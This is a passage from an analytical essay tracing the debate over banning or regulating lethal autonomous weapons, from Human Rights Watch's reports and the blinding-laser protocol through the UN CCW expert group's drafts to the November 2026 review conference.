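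Human Rights Watch then turned to the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. The clause protects people through "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers a case. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons might violate it because many people find them shocking. Its main evidence was a survey that Arkin had helped conduct, in which more than half of participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life in either open warfare or covert operations. The sample was too small to establish what the public thinks, and Human Rights Watch acknowledged that there was no consensus. The clause supports a political case for a new treaty better than it supports the claim that the weapons are already unlawful.

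On accountability, the report went further than the 2011 group, which had left the question open. It considered four candidates for blame:

- A commander may be unable to predict or stop what an autonomous robot does, so command responsibility would seldom apply.
- A programmer is criminally liable only for causing the unlawful act intentionally.
- A manufacturer might be liable in a civil court, but poor and displaced victims of war can rarely sue a foreign company.
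- Punishing the robot would neither deter it nor satisfy its victims.

Human Rights Watch accepted that a commander who recklessly deployed a dangerous robot could be punished. Lewis (2015), in *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, extended this point by arguing that commanders remain responsible for using the weapon within its limits because they have to activate it and set its mission and area. This narrows the accountability gap considerably, but it doesn't cover cases where a careful commander deploys a well-tested robot that fails in a way nobody foresaw.

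Human Rights Watch recommended that all states:

- prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a legally binding international instrument;
- adopt national laws and policies with the same prohibition;
- start reviewing technologies and components that could lead to such weapons, from the very beginning of development.

Human Rights Watch asked roboticists to establish a professional code of conduct for research on autonomous weapons. It pointed to existing codes in synthetic biology and nanotechnology, two fields that Marchant and colleagues had also used as examples. Human Rights Watch also expected national laws to come before the treaty and help establish good practice. Its plan therefore had steps too, but with the treaty fixed in advance as the final one.

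### Where the two approaches part

In 2011, Marchant and colleagues treated the dangers of lethal robots as open questions that states should investigate. ICRAC objected to machines deciding to kill at all, and Human Rights Watch thought the machines could not protect civilians as the law requires. The groups sometimes drew different conclusions from the same facts. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), a reply to critics of a ban, has a passage that matches a sentence in the 2011 article word for word, explaining why nobody can fully predict what a large program will do. Marchant and colleagues used this point to call for more research on reliability, while Human Rights Watch used it to argue that people must control each attack.

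Neither side thought existing law was enough. O'Meara and his co-authors wanted to build on it, while Human Rights Watch wanted to add a specific prohibition. Human Rights Watch cited the first armed Predator drone as an example of how a state can avoid the duty to review new weapons. US military lawyers reportedly saw no need to review it because the unarmed drone and its Hellfire missile had each passed separately. By 2016, Human Rights Watch knew of fewer than 30 states with a review process and of no weapon that a state had publicly abandoned because of one. It answered the objection that a weapon already unlawful needs no new ban by arguing that the law of war mostly governs how armies use weapons, while a treaty could also stop states from developing and producing them.

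Both sides wanted states to act early, for much the same reason. Marchant and colleagues cited a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Before a technology is developed, people know too little about its risks to justify restrictions, and once it is in use, it has too much momentum to restrict. Marchant's group thought lethal robots were in a brief period between the two, when people knew enough to choose a form of governance. Human Rights Watch thought they knew enough to choose a ban. In 2016 it added the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious harm. But it counted only the costs of negotiating and carrying out the treaty. If Arkin is right that robots could spare civilians, a ban could also lead to deaths, and the principle does not settle which risk is greater.

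The sharpest disagreement was over whether to ban autonomous weapons or regulate their use. Lewis argued that the United States, China and Russia were more likely to accept rules on use than a ban, and he cited landmines as precedent. These countries refused to join the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but countries that refused have generally followed the milder CCW rules of 1996. He proposed similar rules for robots, with technical standards and limits on where commanders may use them. Human Rights Watch replied that armies rarely keep a weapon to the safe uses its defenders describe. Defenders of cluster munitions imagined attacks on isolated targets in the desert, but armies fired them into populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

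### The ban on blinding lasers

States had banned a weapon before its widespread use at least once in recent memory, when they adopted the CCW's fourth protocol on 13 October 1995. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. According to *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), it was the first such ban on a specific weapon in more than a century. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* later recommended the protocol to diplomats as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons.

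The ban on blinding lasers took nearly a decade of work, which Doswald-Beck (1996) described from inside the Red Cross in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*. At a Red Cross conference in 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring the use of lasers against people illegal. A few interested states objected, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The Red Cross then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technology, the injuries and the law. Most participants in the last meeting favored a new CCW protocol, but many governments remained indifferent. Some officials doubted that the law should limit injuries to soldiers at all, and asked whether blinding an enemy was not better than killing him.

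By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed having one. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair and advertised its ability to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometer away, and governments could no longer regard the problem as distant. Human Rights Watch published a report on the American lasers in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. The Pentagon reversed its position on 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened.

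This history resolves one of the 2011 group's doubts. The chairman set aside only four half-day sessions to negotiate the laser protocol, so the slow part was persuading governments that they needed one. The history also confirms the group's point about consent, since the conference was likely to require consensus, which would have let one determined state block the text.

The protocol has clear limits as a model for banning autonomous weapons. Marchant and colleagues noted that it does not prohibit developing or stockpiling blinding lasers, whereas Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit developing and producing autonomous weapons. An early draft of the protocol had included a prohibition on production, in brackets. Armies also gave up little under the protocol, because they kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide weapons. Lewis added that blinding lasers cause unnecessary suffering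 however an army uses them, while an autonomous submarine far from any civilians may do nothing unlawful. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, likewise accused Human Rights Watch of ignoring crucial distinctions, though she agreed that autonomous weapons needed new regulation.

Human Rights Watch replied in 2016 that the differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons strengthened its case for a ban, because autonomous weapons would change war far more than lasers would. That larger effect makes a ban more valuable but also harder to obtain, since states are less willing to give up weapons that would transform war than weapons of marginal use. The laser protocol is better evidence for a narrow ban, such as one on machines that choose human targets, which would let navies keep their defensive guns.

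The same history offers some support for soft law. The Red Cross's expert meetings were the kind of dialogue and information sharing the 2011 group recommended, and they produced the medical evidence and the idea of a protocol. But a treaty came only after Sweden had pressed to add lasers to the agenda of a conference on landmines, and after the lasers were nearly on sale. Soft law seems to help produce a treaty when someone is already pushing for one and states must decide by a set date. Without these conditions, it is reasonable for Human Rights Watch to fear that states will still be waiting for norms to form when armies deploy autonomous weapons.

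Autonomous robots may also appear with less warning than blinding lasers did. A company has to build and sell a blinding laser, but an army might make a remotely controlled robot autonomous by changing its software. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun that it began testing on its border with North Korea in 2010, needed a human command to fire, but an engineering journal cited by Human Rights Watch reported that it also had an automatic mode in which it could fire without one. A moratorium on deployment could have kept such modes switched off while states negotiated, but the 2011 group offered it only as one option and did not make the other steps depend on it.

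## What reached the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons

In 2011, Marchant, O'Meara and their co-authors suggested that states could restrict lethal robots through the CCW. By the end of 2013, states had agreed to discuss them there, under the name lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). This is weak evidence that the group influenced the decision, because the CCW already had a protocol on blinding lasers and was an obvious choice. Better evidence would be a participant who brought the group's views to Geneva, or a UN document that cites them. A similar idea in a UN text is weaker evidence, since it could have come from anyone who knew the law of war.

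The CCW has 128 parties, which meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. They can add a protocol on a new weapon, but they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. A new protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a government that blocks one is mostly stopping other governments from making rules for themselves. It may still have reason to object, because the protocol would become a standard by which others judge its weapons, much as Marchant and colleagues expected of Article 36.

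### From the Pentagon to Geneva

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons, on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before development and before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from this double review, provided they do not select people as targets. The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the review.

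This is close to what the 2011 group wanted from governments, since it adds a procedure to existing law without prohibiting a class of weapon. Several of the eleven authors had ties to the Navy and could conceivably have been in contact with the directive's drafters. But Pentagon officials already knew the law of war and the Article 36 procedure, and could have reached the same policy without reading the article.

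The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London in April 2013 to seek a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. It is a coalition of non-governmental organizations whose founders include Human Rights Watch and ICRAC. That same month Article 36, a British member of the coalition named after the treaty provision, proposed the phrase "meaningful human control". It means that a person should control each attack and know enough about the weapon and the situation for that control to be real. The phrase has been easy to support but hard to apply because states have never agreed on how much control is enough.

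In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" to the Human Rights Council. He asked every state to adopt a national moratorium on testing, producing, transferring, deploying and using such weapons until governments had agreed on an international framework. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accepted a proposal from their French chair to hold an expert meeting the following spring, with a mandate limited to discussion.

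### What Heyns took from the 2011 article

Heyns credited Marchant and colleagues with the argument that regulators should look at how people intend to use a robot instead of at its technology. In his report, he also reproduced their list of six activities that arms control treaties restrict, from acquisition to use, and included their four softer measures, from codes of conduct to framework conventions.

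The group's options reached a UN body six months before the CCW took up the subject. Heyns chose among them, which the group had declined to do. He also went further than the group by recommending a moratorium that began with testing and had a condition for ending it.

The citation shows that the article had readers at the UN. It does not show that O'Meara had any influence, because Heyns drew on a text with eleven authors and it is uncertain how much of it O'Meara wrote. It also does not show that diplomats at the CCW chose their mandate because of a list in a report.

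### The expert meeting of May 2014

Arkin, who had co-written the 2011 article with ten others, debated Sharkey at the CCW's first expert meeting in Geneva in May 2014. Arkin supported Heyns's call for a moratorium but still thought a ban premature. Sharkey answered that nobody could guarantee that such weapons would obey the law. Arkin was there because of his own research, so his presence is evidence that the dispute over the ethical governor reached the talks, but only indirect evidence that the 2011 article did. Heyns also addressed the meeting.

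The legal discussion produced more agreement than the technical one. Delegates generally accepted that international humanitarian law applied to autonomous weapons, and the chair's report noted the importance of legal reviews, including those under Article 36. They disagreed about whether this was enough. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban. Some delegations thought meaningful human control was a useful starting point, while others thought the concept needed more work. American officials preferred the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which would allow a weapon to operate unsupervised once a commander has judged it safe to launch.

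### Anderson and Waxman's case against a ban

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, a former Pentagon official, made the best-known argument in these years for relying on the law of war. It appeared in their 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

Anderson and Waxman expected autonomy to arrive in small increments. As missiles and aircraft become faster, designers hand more of a defensive system's decisions to software, and there is no obvious point at which an automated weapon becomes an autonomous one. They argued that a ban would therefore lack a clear line between permitted and prohibited weapons, and that states would struggle to verify it because the difference may lie entirely in the code. Like Arkin, they thought a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. On accountability, they replied that criminal trials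 of individuals are only one way of enforcing the law of war, and that states remain responsible for what their forces do. They did not think the wish to have someone to prosecute could justify giving up a weapon that reduced harm.

They therefore wanted the United States to develop standards through its own weapons reviews, publish as much as it could, and persuade allies to adopt the standards, so that norms would develop from practice without a new treaty.

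O'Meara and Marchant's 2011 group shared Anderson and Waxman's starting point, and the group had already raised the same worries about definition and verification. They differed from Anderson and Waxman over where the process should lead. The group kept a binding treaty among its options, and O'Meara's own chapter, by its reviewers' account, treated existing law as only a first step. Anderson and Waxman had more confidence in existing law and in the country applying it. Their plan works only if that country maintains high standards and wants others to share them.

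### Existing law as a floor or a ceiling

The same split appears in the diplomacy. Britain's Foreign Office said in 2015 that it saw no need for a prohibition because international humanitarian law already provided sufficient regulation. Russia has argued much the same, and has treated national weapons reviews as the proper safeguard. The United States largely favors leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of *Guardian* reporting. Türkiye stated the position most bluntly in 2026, when its delegate said, according to a United Nations transcript, that references to human control and judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and that the talks should not lead to a binding instrument at all.

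These governments want little regulation beyond existing law, whereas O'Meara saw existing law as a minimum to build on. Both positions can sound identical in a speech about the Geneva Conventions, so a state's praise for Article 36 is poor evidence that it had accepted the stepwise approach.

In 2016 the CCW's parties replaced the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the group as building on the earlier discussions. The parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these, humanitarian law applies fully, humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, and states must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. This last requirement follows the wording of Article 36. Under another principle, measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology, a concern the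 2011 group had also expressed. The principles also advise against treating the machines as if they were human, a point similar to Sharkey's complaint about emotional language.

None of this was binding, most of it restated existing duties, and it took five years. It is a fair example of the soft law that the 2011 group had recommended for the early stage.

### A text that combines both approaches

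The two-tier proposal that gained most support afterwards would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross adopted a version in 2021 that would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict and weapons that target people. It would also limit where and when armies may use other autonomous weapons, and against what targets. This would give the ban campaign a prohibition while letting navies keep their defensive guns.

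A 2023 decision required the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase let states draft rules together while disagreeing about whether the rules would be binding. By December 2025 the group had provisional consensus on a draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Much of the draft has a recognizable counterpart in the 2009–2014 debate.

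| Provision in the December 2025 draft | Closest match in the early debate |
|---|---|
| Weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate are off limits. | The existing law that O'Meara and the 2011 group started from |
| States should review new weapons, and review them again after significant changes to how they select targets. | Article 36, extended to later modifications |
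| A weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, including through machine learning in the field. | The 2011 group's worry about robots that learn |
| States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. | Lewis's rules on use, and ICRAC's numerical limits for remotely controlled robots |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" is necessary. | The campaign's "control" beside the Pentagon's "judgment" |
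| States shall not make or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law. | Human Rights Watch's wish to cover production, but for a much smaller class of weapons |

The provision on repeated reviews matters most for the stepwise approach because it begins to address software that changes after deployment. It would also apply to states outside Additional Protocol I, such as the United States, but only as a recommendation, because it uses the word "should".

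The phrase about judgement and control is the part of the text most likely to reflect military-legal thinking. It combines the campaign's vocabulary with that of Directive 3000.09, whose wording American diplomats had been promoting since 2014. That wording can be traced from a military policy to a UN draft through the Pentagon, but not through O'Meara.

Supporters of stronger rules were willing to work with this structure. Human Rights Watch (2026) called the combination of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework, although it had first asked for a complete ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), accepted a later draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty but found two serious gaps. The draft didn't ban weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that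 are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The Red Cross illustrated the second gap with a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily. The bus may be a lawful target when someone programs the weapon but have returned to ordinary service, and so be protected, by the time the weapon strikes. The Red Cross feared that without such additions the text would "merely restate" existing law.

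### What the lawyers removed

The expert group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. It characterizes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other components that is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. The word "capable" resolves one of the puzzles from 2011 because, read literally, it covers a sentry gun with an automatic mode even while its crew keeps that mode off.

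The lawyer Aurel Sari described a different problem with the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have been covered, since the battery can fire without it. The final version covers components "operating together", and in a network the sensor that finds a target and the computer that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. States might then have to conduct Article 36 reviews of equipment that is not a weapon. Sari could not tell whether the drafters had intended this. The 2011 group had faced a similar problem with swarms.

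The rest of the report lost some detail before it was adopted. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia and the United States, among others, had insisted on removing references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They had also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to humanitarian law. Tan (2026), writing for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarized the *Washington Post*'s account of the last day. According to that account, the cameras were off and civil society observers had left. Russia and the United States had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports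 that the deletions included a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI.

Government lawyers clearly shaped the UN text, and they used existing law to do it. However, they mostly removed provisions that a stepwise approach would have added. For example, a requirement that weapons behave predictably is a modest next step from the 2011 group's call for research on reliability, and falls well short of a ban.

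The episode is also awkward for Anderson and Waxman, because norms can spread from American practice only if that practice stays stable long enough for others to copy it. As Tan reported, several deleted provisions resembled ones in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, including checks that rely on human judgment. President Trump had ordered a revision of that directive in June 2026, with a 90-day deadline, and the government had not published the new version by late September.

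### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty grew quickly before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. Forty-two states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will 2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign is now called, counted more than 70 such states by August 2026. During the conference, it raised its count of states in favor of a binding instrument to 98. An Irish-led group proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with an expert group to deliver a draft protocol at the end.

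The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended after four in the morning on the 21st. Løvold works for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the changes in wording in detail. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday, square brackets marking disagreement surrounded its main provisions. On Friday a new version proposed a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law, strengthen its implementation and develop further rules "where appropriate".

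The proposed "framework protocol" came closer than any other proposal in the talks to the 2011 group's last step, a framework convention. This doesn't mean that anyone had the group's article in mind. The CCW is itself a framework convention, with five protocols on particular weapons, and delegates were unsure what a framework inside a framework would do. The idea lasted only a few hours before the "framework protocol" became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and finally just an "instrument". Russia still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", so both were removed.

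States eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel had opposed them. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, still called the agreement a significant achievement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the UN secretary-general had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026.

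In form this is incremental governance, with a process now and duties that may follow. It lacks the features that made the ozone agreements work, because the parties have not settled whether the result will be binding and any single government can block a binding one. There is also no moratorium, so states may go on developing and deploying the weapons until 2028 and beyond. The Associated Press reported activists' claims that drones able to strike on their own had already appeared in some conflicts, though not widely.

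The ban campaign's alternative is to leave the CCW, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. The UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote, passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favor. In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, with Russia and, this time, the United States among those opposed. A treaty made outside the CCW could be stricter and quicker, but the countries building the most advanced weapons would probably not join it.
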